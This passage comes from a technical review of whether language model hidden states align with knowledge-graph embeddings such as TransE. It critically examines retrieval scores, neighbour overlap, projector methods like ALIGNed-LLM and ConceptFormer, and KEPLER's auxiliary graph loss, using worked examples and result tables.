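To test the match, researchers fit the map on some entities, apply it to the hidden states of others, and find the graph vectors nearest to each mapped state. The retrieval score P@k is the share of these other entities whose own graph vector is among the $k$ nearest.

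It's important to test on new entities, as a small example shows. Suppose we fit an unrestricted map on Paris and Tokyo only.

| Entity | Hidden state | Graph vector | Output of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tokyo | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cairo | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 1) |

The map fits Paris and Tokyo exactly but fails for Cairo, whose output is closer to both other cities' vectors than to its own. It would have fitted Paris and Tokyo exactly whatever their graph vectors were. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can fit any graph vectors for up to 4,096 entities if their hidden states are linearly independent. An orthogonal map preserves angles, so it can't fit even Paris and Tokyo, whose hidden states are at right angles but whose graph vectors are 45 degrees apart.

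A more flexible map can also do worse on new data. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between language models trained on different languages, using about 4,000 translated sentences per pair. On new sentences, an affine map had a lower squared error than a rotation (0.44 vs. 0.69), but the rotation found the right translation more often (88.7% vs. 81.4%). They attribute this to the affine map stretching some directions, which reduces the error but distorts the angles that retrieval depends on.

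Even perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee that points have the same nearest neighbours in both spaces. For example, suppose the first space has points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the second multiplies the first coordinate by 4, which gives (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). A linear map retrieves every point correctly, but the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) changes from the second point to the third.

Neighbour overlap measures how closely two spaces match without fitting a map between them. It is the share of an entity's $k$ nearest neighbours in one space that are also among its $k$ nearest in the other, averaged over all entities. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated spaces have an average overlap of $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ entities. With $k = 10$, that is 0.25% for 4,001 entities but 50% for 21. Scores based on all pairwise distances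 or dot products can be high even for independent random vectors, if the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of entities. Picking the best of many pairs of layers inflates any score further.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling how items in the two spaces are paired. After this correction, image models and language models still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. The apparent growth of global similarity with model size largely disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, a global score still rose with size after the average for shuffled pairs was subtracted, and reducing every model to 128 dimensions barely changed the trend.

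### Common words and Wikidata

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) made an early comparison of language models with a large knowledge graph in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*. They looked up the entities matching 20,000 common English words in BigGraph, a set of 200-dimensional embeddings trained on the public knowledge graph Wikidata. They also used two 512-dimensional embeddings of a Wikidata subset, one made with TransE and one with ComplEx, which uses complex numbers. They compared these embeddings with 21 language models from the OPT, Pythia, GPT and BERT families.

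They reduced the language models' vectors to the same number of dimensions as the graph vectors, fitted Procrustes maps on 16,000 words, and tested the maps on the other 4,000. The table shows P@50 for the largest model in each family, compared with 1.25% by chance.

| Language model | BigGraph | TransE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| OPT-6.7B | 20% | 53% | 44% |
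| BERT-base | 24% | 51% | 39% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 28% | 65% | 48% |

The spaces clearly have something in common. But P@50 is lenient, and a map could reach these scores by recovering only broad categories. If the 4,000 words fell into 22 equally large groups, such as foods or places, a map that found the right group and guessed at random within it would score about 27%, nearly as much as the best BigGraph result. With about 52 groups, such a map would match the 65% result for TransE.

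Christiansen and colleagues emphasize that larger models matched the graph embeddings better. The trend line rose with size in 90 of 96 combinations of model family, graph embedding, type of map and $k$. These combinations aren't independent, since the four values of $k$ come from the same rankings. Each line is also based on only five or six models. Size doesn't predict the match across families. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, did far better than Pythia-6.9B. With ridge regression, an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights, the largest model in a family sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The researchers suspect noise in the extra dimensions, which the dimensionality reduction before Procrustes removes.

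One of their tests did involve relations. It used analogies between Chinese cities and their provinces, such as "Hefei is to Anhui as Guiyang is to Guizhou", and scores again rose with size. But the published formula computes Hefei − Anhui + Guiyang. If adding a vector takes a city to its province, this formula moves Guiyang away from Guizhou. Unless the formula is a misprint, a correct answer may mostly reflect that Guiyang and Guizhou have similar vectors.

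These matches are far too coarse to support the researchers' conclusion that their results settle whether language models understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### What should a family tree look like?

The match depends heavily on the choice of graph embedding. Ada-002 matches BigGraph at 28% and TransE at 65%, although both embeddings come from Wikidata. Some of the gap may be due to the different numbers of dimensions. It also raises the problem that a graph specifies which triples are true but not which vectors its entities should have.

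In *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024), Baek, Li and Tegmark ran into this problem when they asked whether different models represent family trees in the same way. They trained small networks to learn who descends from whom in a 15-person tree, with two numbers per person. The networks arranged the people so that each person's descendants lay inside a cone below that person. With a cone that opens at a right angle, person $j$ at $(x_j, y_j)$ descends from person $i$ at $(x_i, y_i)$ exactly when

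$$|x_j - x_i| \le y_i - y_j$$

If a grandmother is at (0, 2), her daughter at (−1, 1), her son at (1, 1) and the son's child at (1, 0), the child is inside the grandmother's and the son's cones but outside the daughter's.

TransE can't represent this relation exactly, because adding one vector to the grandmother's can't give both her son's vector and his child's unless those two are identical. A model's hidden states could therefore encode the family tree perfectly as cones and still match a TransE embedding of the same family poorly.

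The researchers then gave five language models fictional family histories and trained a probe to find a cone-like subspace in the hidden states. Transplanting activations from one family's prompt into another's changed the answers accordingly, so the subspace affects the output. Because the family tree was in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show how models store families they learned about in training.

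They also joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another with a trained linear adapter, and measured how much this worsened next-token prediction. Results were mixed across models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Next-token loss depends on much more than family relations, so even a good result would be little evidence about trees in particular.

The 2024 version reported hints that models share one representation. For the Kennedy family, vectors from Llama-3.1-70B matched those of small networks better than random vectors did. Random vectors are a weak baseline, because the main directions in the language models' vectors often encoded gender and generation, and those alone could beat random vectors without any link between parent and child. Even the small networks' vectors didn't always match each other. Of 123 networks that learned the Kennedy descendants perfectly,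 only 57 had vectors that worked almost perfectly with a reference network's decoder. The 2025 NeurIPS abstract of *Investigating Representation Universality* is more cautious, and concludes that the lack of a "ground truth" representation makes it hard to study how language models represent graphs.

### Matching passages to biomedical facts

Another approach treats matching as a retrieval problem and doesn't require the two spaces to have the same shape. *A Comparative Study on Structural and Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings* (Kalinowski and An, 2020) proposed using linear maps from sentence vectors to graph vectors to find the fact that a sentence states. *Aligning Biomedical Texts and Knowledge Graphs* (Bisliouk, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) compared many ways to do this, using 22,293 facts about how chemicals affect genes, paired with short passages from research abstracts.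 The text vectors came from BioBERT and PubMedBERT, two encoders that read a whole passage at once, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that generate text.

Both the text encoder and the graph embedding stayed fixed, and only a small map $g$ between them was trained. For a passage $x_i$ and the vector $t_i$ of its fact, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(x_i), t_i)/0.07\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(g(x_i), t_j)/0.07\big)}$$

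where $j$ runs over the facts in the same training batch. Like Paccanaro and Hinton's formula, this rewards being closer to the right answer than to the alternatives.

The table shows the best version for each direction of the map. The baseline writes each fact out as text and compares it with the passages using BioBERT alone. The score is the average of 1/rank for the right answer, as a percentage.

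| Method | Score, passage → fact | Median rank | Score, fact → passage | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder alone | 8.4 | 927 | 7.4 | 845 |
| Text mapped to graph space | 16.0 | 38 | 12.1 | 55 |
| Graph mapped to text space | 3.8 | 349 | 5.9 | 147 |
| Trained in both directions | 15.2 | 48 | 5.7 | 159 |

Bisliouk and colleagues suggest that mapping text to the graph is easier than the reverse because the map only has to discard information. A map from the graph to text would have to reconstruct a passage's wording and context from a bare fact.

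Apart from direction, the method of combining the subject, relation and object vectors into one vector for the fact mattered most. It explained 87% of the variation in scores for finding facts and 62% for finding passages. The choice of graph embedding explained 6% and 3%, respectively. The type of map, the text encoder and the use of deliberately corrupted facts in training each explained less than 1%.

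Joining the three vectors end to end gave an average score of 14.0 for finding facts, while no other combination exceeded 3.9. One of the others was $|s + r - o|$, computed for each coordinate. It does badly because in a perfect TransE embedding it would be zero for every true fact, so all true facts would look the same. But the joined vector is also three times as long, and the study can't separate the effect of length from the benefit of keeping the parts distinct. Among versions that used joined vectors, a plain linear map was better at finding facts than either of the more complex maps.

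A linear map to a joined vector is equivalent to three linear maps that predict the subject's, relation's and object's vectors from the same passage. It can succeed if the passage's vector encodes which chemical, effect and gene the passage is about, even if passages and facts are arranged quite differently. The chemical and gene should be fairly easy to identify, because the researchers selected passages that name both. Even so, the right fact ranked first for only 8.7% of passages.

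### Judging triples from hidden states

Hidden states can also help judge whether a triple is true, without any graph vectors. In *Bridging LLMs and KGs without Fine-Tuning*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned each triple into a question such as "Is this true: Paris is the capital of France?" They then trained a small neural network to classify the triple as true or false from the last token's hidden state in a middle layer of LLaMA-7B. They usually trained it on 3,000 examples, or 10,000 for the medical graph UMLS, while TransE trained on the full graph. The table shows accuracy.

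| Graph | TransE | LLaMA's own answer | Classifier on hidden state | Same, with entity descriptions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB13 (people) | 81.5% | 69.9% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| FB15K-237N (general facts) | 69.7% | 57.3% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 88.4% | 45.8% | 85.8% | 93.4% |
| UMLS (medicine) | 84.5% | 65.8% | 88.2% | 86.2% |

The classifier beat the model's own answers on every graph, so the hidden states contain information about truth that those answers don't reflect well. Logistic regression, which is linear, did almost as well as the small network. The last column partly measures reading comprehension, because the descriptions can contain the answer.

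These results are about as good as TransE's, but they don't show that the hidden states are arranged like a TransE embedding. TransE computes a triple's score from separate vectors for Paris and France. The classifier takes a single state for the whole question and needs only one number from it. Suppose one coordinate of that state were +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and all the others were random. The classifier would label every statement correctly, but the distances between states would contain no information about which entities are related.

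The classifiers also transferred unevenly between graphs. One trained on FB13 reached 79% on WN18RR, but one trained on WN18RR reached only 59% on FB13, and the medical classifier scored 51–53% on the other three graphs. So Xue and colleagues did not find a single direction for truth that works equally well for every kind of fact.

### From neighbours to relations

If a rotation $Q$ mapped every graph vector exactly to the matching hidden state, the relations would carry over too. A translation by $r$ in the graph space would become a translation by $Qr$ in the hidden-state space, because $Q(s + r) = Qs + Qr$. Matching neighbours in the two spaces doesn't guarantee this.

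| Entity | Space 1 | Space 2 |
|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Paris | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Japan | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Tokyo | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |

In both spaces, each country and its capital are each other's nearest neighbours, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 100%. In space 1, adding (0, 1) to a country gives its capital. In space 2, adding (0, 1) to Japan gives (10, 1), which is on the opposite side of Japan from Tokyo. With enough countries, and capitals in arbitrary directions around them, no affine map would take every country to its capital either. Neighbour lists also don't label relations, so they can't distinguish "capital of" from "largest city in".

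Low neighbour overlap is weak evidence that a language model lacks a graph's relations. Stretching the whole space with an invertible matrix, as with the equivalent models that Marconato and colleagues studied, can change which entities are nearest to each other, but affine relations stay affine.

A more direct test is to insert an entity's vector into a language model and check whether the model then gives that entity's attributes. Zhou and colleagues did this between two language models, rotating an English model's states for one country and putting them into a German model in place of another country's. The capital of the inserted country became more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own states and about 50% for random vectors. A rise in probability is easier to achieve than a changed answer, but the rotation had been fitted on ordinary sentences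 rather than capitals. The same test with graph vectors would show whether a language model can use a graph's vector for Japan as it uses its own. Projectors, which are small networks trained to feed graph vectors into a model, come close to this test.

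## Can a frozen model use knowledge-graph vectors through a projector?

A projector converts a knowledge-graph vector into the kind of vector a language model normally gets from its token-embedding table. The model can then process an entity from the graph as if it were one more word in the prompt. Language models usually answer more questions correctly with this extra input, but it is much less clear that they use the graph's relations to do so. Three of the six methods described here also change the language model, so the model is not frozen in those cases.

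### From a TransE vector to an answer

Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, present a method called ALIGNed-LLM. One of its uses is answering questions about company ownership for a European central bank. In their example, the bank's graph contains both BetaCorp and a separate company named Beta Corp Spa. For a question such as "Who controls Beta Corp Spa?", the method works as follows:

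1. TransE, trained on the graph beforehand, supplies one vector $x$ of 512 or 1,024 numbers for each entity. These vectors never change afterwards.
2. The system looks up the vector for Beta Corp Spa. The dataset specifies which entity each question is about, so the system doesn't have to work this out.
3. The projector computes $h = Wx + b$, or passes $x$ through a small non-linear network.
4. The system joins $h$ to the token embeddings of the question, as one extra position.
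5. The language model generates the answer.

In the first of two training stages, Nishat and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the projector, for 50 or 100 passes through the data. The prompt contains the entity's vector but not the question, and the loss rewards the right response. In the second stage, which lasts one pass, they train the projector together with the language model's head, the layer that produces the token scores, so the final model is not frozen. They also mention using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights.

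The ALIGNed-LLM paper tested three language models on four question sets. The baselines are the same models fine-tuned on text questions and answers from the same graphs. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, first for the baseline and then for ALIGNed-LLM.

| Questions | TinyLlama-1.1B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 53.9% → 65.2% | 22.1% → 60.5% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
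| YAGO3-10 (general facts) | 25.3% → 30.1% | 0.0% → 13.4% | 29.6% → 31.3% |
| Company ownership | 76.6% → 90.1% | 38.0% → 48.8% | 64.8% → 71.3% |
| Mintaka (complex questions) | 38.9% → 40.2% | 55.2% → 56.8% | 57.6% → 63.0% |

Every score rose, but the largest gain, Mistral's, is the least informative because something probably went wrong when its baseline was fine-tuned. That baseline got 0% on YAGO3-10 and 22.1% on Wikidata, far below a model with less than a sixth of its parameters. The smallest gain, Vicuna's on Wikidata, amounts to four or five of 633 questions.

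Nishat and colleagues report that 22 of 24 significance tests favoured their method. Each test compares only four pairs of scores, such as BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, which are slightly different measures of how well the same answers overlap with the correct ones. A significant result therefore means that these scores rose together, but it gives little evidence that the gain would recur on new questions.

The vector might help just by giving each company a distinct label. "BetaCorp" and "Beta Corp Spa" share most of their tokens, but any two different vectors, even random ones, would distinguish them. An analysis of 200 errors from each TinyLlama model fits this explanation. The baseline gave Orsini SpA, a very common company, in 37.5% of these answers, compared with 15% for ALIGNed-LLM. A model that can tell companies apart should be less likely to guess the most common answer, even without access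 to the graph's structure.

A label is useful only if the model learned facts associated with it during training. The company data has about eight training questions per entity, often including several phrasings of the same question, so a model could learn a company's facts under an arbitrary label. YAGO3-10 has 112,981 questions and exactly as many entities, which suggests one question per entity. If so, the test questions are about entities that were not the subject of any training question, and a random vector would be useless. The gains for TinyLlama and Vicuna were smaller on YAGO3-10 (4.8 and 1.7 points, compared with 13.5 and 6.5 on company ownership), but they are better evidence that TransE vectors carry information the model can use. That information could still be coarse. For example, if a person's vector lies among those of other Italians, the model has a better chance of guessing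 the birthplace.

### How other methods present the graph

The other five methods differ in what they feed in and what they train. Their results come from different tests, so they can't be ranked.

| Method | Input from the graph | Language model | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptFormer | 1–20 vectors per entity | GPT-2 (0.1B), frozen | Correct object in the top ten on Wikipedia sentences: 19.5% without vectors, 72.5% with 15 |
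| Coppolillo's method | one vector for a whole small graph | Gemma 2B, frozen | Average accuracy on 18 types of question about synthetic graphs: 71%, compared with 17% for prompt tuning |
| SAT | one vector for each entity near the subject | Llama-2-Chat-7B, frozen | Judging triples from FB15k-237N: 82.7% correct, compared with 77.7% for an earlier projector method |
| ReaLM | 32 code tokens per entity | Llama-3.2, with LoRA | Right entity ranked first on FB15k-237: 40.2%, compared with 39.3% for an earlier code-based method |
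| SLiNT | vectors at marked places in a text prompt | Llama-2-7B, with LoRA | Average of 1/rank on FB15k-237: 0.443, compared with 0.439 for the closest earlier method |

Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto (2025), in *ConceptFormer*, avoid the problem of arbitrary labels by keeping the subjects of the test sentences out of the training sentences. For each entity, they take up to 100 neighbours from Wikidata and condense them into a few vectors. If $x_i$ is the vector for neighbour $i$ and $e_i$ is the vector for the relation that links it to the entity, each condensed vector has the form

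$$c_n = g\Big(\sum_i a_{n,i}\,V_n x_i\Big), \qquad a_{n,i} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_n\cdot(K_n x_i + e_i)}{\sqrt{768}}\right)$$

The vector $q_n$ comes from the entity itself, the matrices $V_n$ and $K_n$ are trainable, $g$ is a small network, and the weights $a_{n,i}$ add up to one. Each relation influences the weight of the neighbour it connects to the entity, but the relation's own vector isn't part of the sum.

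The result is a weighted mixture of neighbours. For example, one of Albert Einstein's neighbours is "walrus moustache", through the relation "facial hair". GPT-2 could complete a sentence about his moustache by picking the only neighbour of the right type, without information about which relation linked it to him. The right answer is also normally among the neighbours, so the task is more like reading a compressed list than inferring a missing fact.

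With a single ConceptFormer vector, GPT-2 ranked the correct object in its top ten for 61.1% of Wikipedia sentences, compared with 32.4% when Barmettler and colleagues wrote the neighbours into the prompt as text. But ConceptFormer had trained on millions of similar sentences, while GPT-2 had no training on the text version. On synthetic sentences, which GPT-2 couldn't have seen in its own training, text did slightly better than the best set of vectors (41.3% vs. 38.2%).

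*Injecting Knowledge Graphs into Large Language Models* (Coppolillo, 2025) compresses the graph furthest. Its TransE version computes the mismatch $s + r - o$ for every triple and combines them over the whole graph, separately for each of 64 coordinates. A linear map turns the resulting 64 numbers into one input vector, which accompanies a question and a text description of the graph.

Coppolillo uses TransE's formula but adjusts the entity and relation vectors to improve Gemma's answers, with a loss that doesn't require $s + r$ to be close to $o$. A perfect TransE embedding would give every graph the same vector of zeros. Coppolillo's graph vectors also differed depending on whether the training questions were about existence, counting or identification.

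Prompt tuning is a useful control because it also trains extra input vectors for a frozen model, but uses the same vectors for every graph. Its low score suggests that the gain depends on information about the particular graph. However, the 71% is slightly inflated because it averages the best test scores among four embedding methods for each type of question. If one method were used throughout, the average would be 69% with RotatE, which represents relations as rotations, or 59% with TransE.

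High scores on these questions also don't always require following links. Every node in the synthetic graphs neighbours every other node, so the answer to "Which nodes have an X as neighbour?" is nearly all of them. The method got 93% of those questions right. It got only 8% right on "Which nodes are Xs?", which involves no links but requires picking out particular nodes.

### Graph vectors made from text, and codes made from graph vectors

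Graph vectors can contain a lot of text information before they reach the projector. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) present SAT in *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning*. They first train a graph encoder so that each entity's vector lies close to the vector for its description, usually the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article, and far from the vectors for other entities' descriptions. They do the same with small subgraphs and the passages that GPT-4 extracted them from. Then they freeze the encoder and the language model and train only a two-layer projector.

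SAT's results depend a good deal on the entity descriptions, so its gains can't all be credited to graph structure. On FB15k-237N, the right entity came first for 38.6% of queries. This fell to 35.1% when Liu and colleagues used only entity names as descriptions, and to 32.8% when they replaced 10% of the description paragraphs with random ones.

One SAT example shows how a model could succeed without using relations. The task is to complete the triple (Charles Dickens, influenced by, ?), and the prompt contains vectors for Dickens, Paul Auster, Leo Tolstoy, William Shakespeare and "author", with no relations between them. SAT correctly answers Shakespeare, the only writer on the list who lived before Dickens. If the projector merely lets Llama recognize the five entities, Llama can still choose Shakespeare using what it learned from text.

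*ReaLM* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model sequences of codes instead of continuous vectors. It turns each RotatE vector into codes through residual quantization, which approximates a vector in steps. To encode (2.3, 0.9), for example, the first step might choose (2, 1) from a fixed list of vectors, leaving a remainder of (0.3, −0.1). The second step chooses the vector closest to that remainder from another list, perhaps (0.25, 0), and so on. ReaLM uses 32 steps, typically with 1,000 vectors on each list, and adds 1,000 new tokens to the language model's vocabulary.

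However, the model doesn't receive the RotatE geometry in its original form. Code 17, for example, uses the same token at all 32 steps, although it refers to a different vector at each step. Guo and colleagues initialize the token's embedding as the sum of those 32 vectors, so adding up an entity's token embeddings doesn't recover its graph vector. Similar entities will tend to have similar code sequences, which preserves some of the structure. The language model then learns to interpret and generate these sequences through LoRA and updates to the new embeddings.

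It's unclear how much the spelling itself contributes. Guo and colleagues varied the number of codes. They also removed a separate check on entity types, which lowered the first-place score on FB15k-237 from 40.2% to 38.2%. A comparison with randomly assigned codes would be more informative. They mention an earlier method, RandomEQ, which builds compact graph embeddings from random assignments and still gets competitive results, though without a language model.

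### What the vectors add to the text

*SLiNT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama much of the graph's information as text. The prompt contains the query, a description of the known entity, some related triples and a list of candidate answers. A separate graph-embedding model has already ranked the candidates. SLiNT then inserts graph vectors at the positions of the query and the candidates.

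Removing the inserted vectors from SLiNT lowered its average of 1/rank from 0.443 to 0.433 on FB15k-237, and from 0.626 to 0.615 on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings. The model that ranked the candidates scores 0.389 on FB15k-237 by itself, so most of SLiNT's improvement over it there remains without the vectors. Yang and colleagues describe Llama as a frozen backbone, but the LoRA matrices they train also change its computation.

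Vectors helped more in *Filter-then-Generate* (2024), which uses a similar setup with a shortlist of candidates. On FB15k-237, the right entity came first for 27.9% of queries without information about the subject's neighbours, 29.5% with the neighbours as text, and 32.1% with graph vectors as well. On NELL-995, where entities have fewer than two links on average, the three scores were 46.9%, 47.1% and 47.9%. So vectors can improve accuracy even when the model already has the neighbours as text, although part of the gain could come from the extra trainable parameters.

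Liu and colleagues also made the reverse comparison, adding text to the vectors. Of the kinds of extra information they tested with SAT, graph vectors together with entity names worked best. Adding full descriptions as well lowered the score on one of the two datasets. The names help even though the graph vectors were trained to match text about the same entities, which suggests that the projected vectors don't identify the entities as clearly as their names do. In *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025), written rules about categories and relations changed the results by 16–20%, and the researchers conclude that the rules had more impact than the graph vectors.

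Results also depend on how the vectors enter the model. *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) lets each text token retrieve information from graph vectors through an additional attention mechanism. Putting the vectors at the start of the prompt instead lowered the mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237 from 0.488 to 0.425. Replacing the query-specific graph vectors with standard pretrained ones also lowered the scores. A weak result from a simple projector could therefore mean that the model used the vectors poorly, even if they contained useful information.

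In their main experiments with ConceptFormer, Barmettler and colleagues made the input vectors by feeding the names of neighbours and relations through a language model and averaging the final hidden states. Replacing these with BigGraph embeddings, which are made from the graph, gave no consistent advantage. ConceptFormer gets graph information either way, because the graph determines which neighbours it receives. But it apparently doesn't need the geometry of a graph embedding.

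Studies of related systems also suggest that models make limited use of graph structure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined question-answering systems that combine a language model with a graph neural network, which repeatedly passes information between linked nodes. In *GNN is a Counter?*, they replaced this network with a very simple one that does little more than count, and the replacement outperformed all the existing graph modules on two common-sense benchmarks. The questions may have required only counting, so the result is evidence about the benchmarks as well as the networks.

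*When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) tested language models on graphs whose nodes come with text. In most cases, the models did better with a prompt format that left out the links than with one that encoded them. Larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, were no better at using the links. When the text already contains enough information to answer, the structure may only add noise.

The most direct test of graph tokens is *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026), which varies the format and content of the instructions to see whether models respond appropriately. The models were sometimes too sensitive to these changes and sometimes not sensitive enough, and they relied heavily on text. The graph tokens contained task-relevant information and the models attended to them, but how much the models used them depended on the model and the wording. High attention to a graph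 token is therefore weak evidence that a model understands it. Further training on varied instructions improved results on those instructions but did not fully solve the problem.

The main experiments on the six methods lack comparisons with random and shuffled vectors. Both are needed. Retraining the projector with a fixed random vector for each entity would show how much a distinct label contributes, while giving each entity another entity's vector at test time, without retraining, would show whether the model relies on the vectors at all. Testing on entities absent from training would make it hard for a model to succeed by memorizing labels.

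### A translation into the model's inputs

If all of a language model's weights stay frozen, training the projector produces a translation from graph vectors into inputs that the model can already process. The model's hidden states for ordinary text don't change at all. The state for "Paris" doesn't move closer to the state for "France", and the model's map for "capital of" doesn't become more linear. Adding a projected vector to a prompt can change the hidden states that come after it, but so can adding a word.

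Good answers also don't depend on the graph vectors having one particular geometry. If we multiplied every graph vector by an invertible matrix $M$, we could cancel the effect by changing a linear projector's matrix from $W$ to $WM^{-1}$, much as one matrix cancels another in the equivalent models that Marconato and colleagues studied. The language model would then receive exactly the same inputs and give the same answers. Non-linear projectors can undo more complicated distortions.

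Like a rotation, a linear projector preserves TransE's translations, so a relation is still a single added vector among the projected inputs. But the language model may not use the relation that way. We could test this by adding the TransE vector for "located in" to the one for Lyon, projecting the sum, and asking the model questions about it. If the model answered as it does for France's own projected vector, it would at least be interpreting TransE's translations correctly. Correct answers about Lyon's own vector don't show this.

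ALIGNed-LLM, ReaLM and SLiNT use LoRA, which can change the model's hidden states. Even so, better answers don't show that those states have taken on the graph's geometry, because the model could learn to use the new inputs while its representations of ordinary text stay much the same.

Freezing the model preserves its other abilities and lets one copy work with several graphs through different projectors. The projector can also be very small. A linear map from 1,024 numbers to TinyLlama's input width of 2,048 has about 2.1 million parameters, compared with 1.1 billion in the model. A small projector mainly reduces training and storage, because the full model still has to run. SAT's projector still took 70 hours to train on YAGO3-10, compared with 13 hours for an older method that was much less accurate.

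Using vectors also shortens the prompt. In the experiments, an entity's neighbours took 130 tokens on average when written as text, and up to 800 for famous subjects, while ConceptFormer used at most 20 vectors. ConceptFormer can also compute the vectors in advance and store them in a table. These benefits matter most for small models and for prompts that mention many entities. When there is room for text, a larger model can do better without a projector. LLaMA-2 7B, given the neighbours as text, had the correct object in its top ten for 90.6% of the Wikipedia sentences.

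Updating the facts is easier than retraining the language model. Nishat and colleagues note that their method needs only new graph embeddings when the graph changes. But if TransE starts again from random values, its new coordinates won't match the old projector. Either the old vectors must stay fixed while TransE learns the new ones, or the projector must be retrained. ConceptFormer can use its existing projector to compute a new entity's vectors directly from the entity's neighbours.

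## Can a graph-based loss reshape the model's own representations?

A projector leaves a frozen model's hidden states for ordinary text unchanged, so changing them requires updating the model's own weights. The direct way to push those states towards a knowledge graph is to add an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty on top of the usual one for predicting words. The attempts described here mostly use encoders, which read a whole passage at once and learn by filling in masked words. The resulting models can predict missing links well, and some do slightly better on tasks about entities. It is much less certain that the graph's facts caused those gains, or that the states for words in ordinary sentences took on the graph's geometry.

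### TransE on top of RoBERTa

*KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) is the classic attempt. It continues training a 12-layer RoBERTa encoder with 768-dimensional hidden states, using two losses at once. One is RoBERTa's original loss for predicting masked words, computed on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The other uses Wikidata5M, a graph built for the paper, with 4.6 million entities, 822 relations and 20.6 million triples. Each entity has a description taken from the opening section of its Wikipedia article.

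In TransE, France has a stored vector that training adjusts directly. In KEPLER, RoBERTa reads the description of France, and its last-layer state at a start marker before the text serves as the vector $o$. The subject's vector $s$ comes from the subject's description in the same way. Only the relations have stored vectors, $r$. The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + L_{\text{graph}}, \qquad L_{\text{graph}} = -\log\sigma(\gamma - d) - \log\sigma(d' - \gamma)$$

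where $d = \lVert s + r - o\rVert_1$ is the distance for a true triple, $d'$ is the distance for a corrupted one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The subscript 1 means that the distance adds up the absolute differences in all coordinates. TransE's original loss compares the two distances with each other, but this one compares each of them with a fixed threshold, $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4$, distances of 3 and 6 give a loss of 0.44, while distances of 1 and 9 give 0.06.

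The gradient of $L_{\text{graph}}$ passes back through all 12 layers, so it can change how RoBERTa processes any text. But $L_{\text{graph}}$ constrains only one state per description, the last-layer state at the start marker, while the masked-word loss uses the last-layer states at the masked words. The effect that brings Paris and Lyon together in TransE therefore applies to summaries of their descriptions, which RoBERTa doesn't need for predicting words. $L_{\text{graph}}$ doesn't require the state for "Paris" in an ordinary sentence, plus $r$, to be near the state for "France".

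### Worse than TransE on known entities, better on new ones

Wang and colleagues tested link prediction by removing the subject or object of a triple and ranking all 4.6 million entities as candidates. The table shows the results.

| Method | Corrupted triples per true one | Average of 1/rank | Right entity in top ten | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 64 | 0.253 | 39.2% | 109,370 |
| TransE | 1 | 0.060 | 13.6% | 406,957 |
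| RoBERTa without the graph loss | none | 0.001 | 0.3% | 1,381,597 |
| KEPLER | 1 | 0.154 | 24.4% | 14,454 |
| KEPLER, subject read together with the relation | 1 | 0.210 | 27.7% | 20,267 |

The graph loss clearly changed the start-marker states, since RoBERTa alone scores almost nothing. But TransE was still better at ranking the right entity near the top. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation KEPLER needs. For each corrupted triple, RoBERTa must encode another description of up to 512 tokens, whereas TransE only looks up a vector. KEPLER was therefore limited to one corrupted triple for each true one, and to 30 passes through the data, compared with TransE's 1,000. TransE did much worse than KEPLER when it was also limited to one corrupted triple for each true one.

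A single random replacement also provides a weak training signal. A third of the entities in Wikidata5M are people, so the replacement for France will often be a person, which is easy to reject. Ranking France above Belgium requires finer distinctions, but a random replacement is rarely that similar to the original entity.

KEPLER's mean rank is far better than TransE's, at about the top 0.3% of entities. The descriptions probably explain most of this difference, since they provide information even about entities with few links in the graph. An older method called DKRL also uses descriptions, but with a much smaller network. Its mean rank was 31,566, and its average of 1/rank (0.160) was slightly higher than that of the main version of KEPLER.

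The larger language model was more useful for entities that were absent from the training graph. TransE has no vectors for these entities, but KEPLER can compute vectors from their descriptions. With 7,475 candidates, the main version of KEPLER averaged 0.351, compared with 0.231 for DKRL and 0.074 for RoBERTa. These scores are higher than those in the table because there were fewer candidates.

### What happened to the language tasks

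Training on more text might by itself change RoBERTa, so Wang and colleagues trained a control model on the same text without the graph loss. The table compares the models' scores, in percent.

| Test | RoBERTa | Extra text only | KEPLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two entities in a sentence (TACRED) | 70.7 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Type of an entity (OpenEntity) | 75.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
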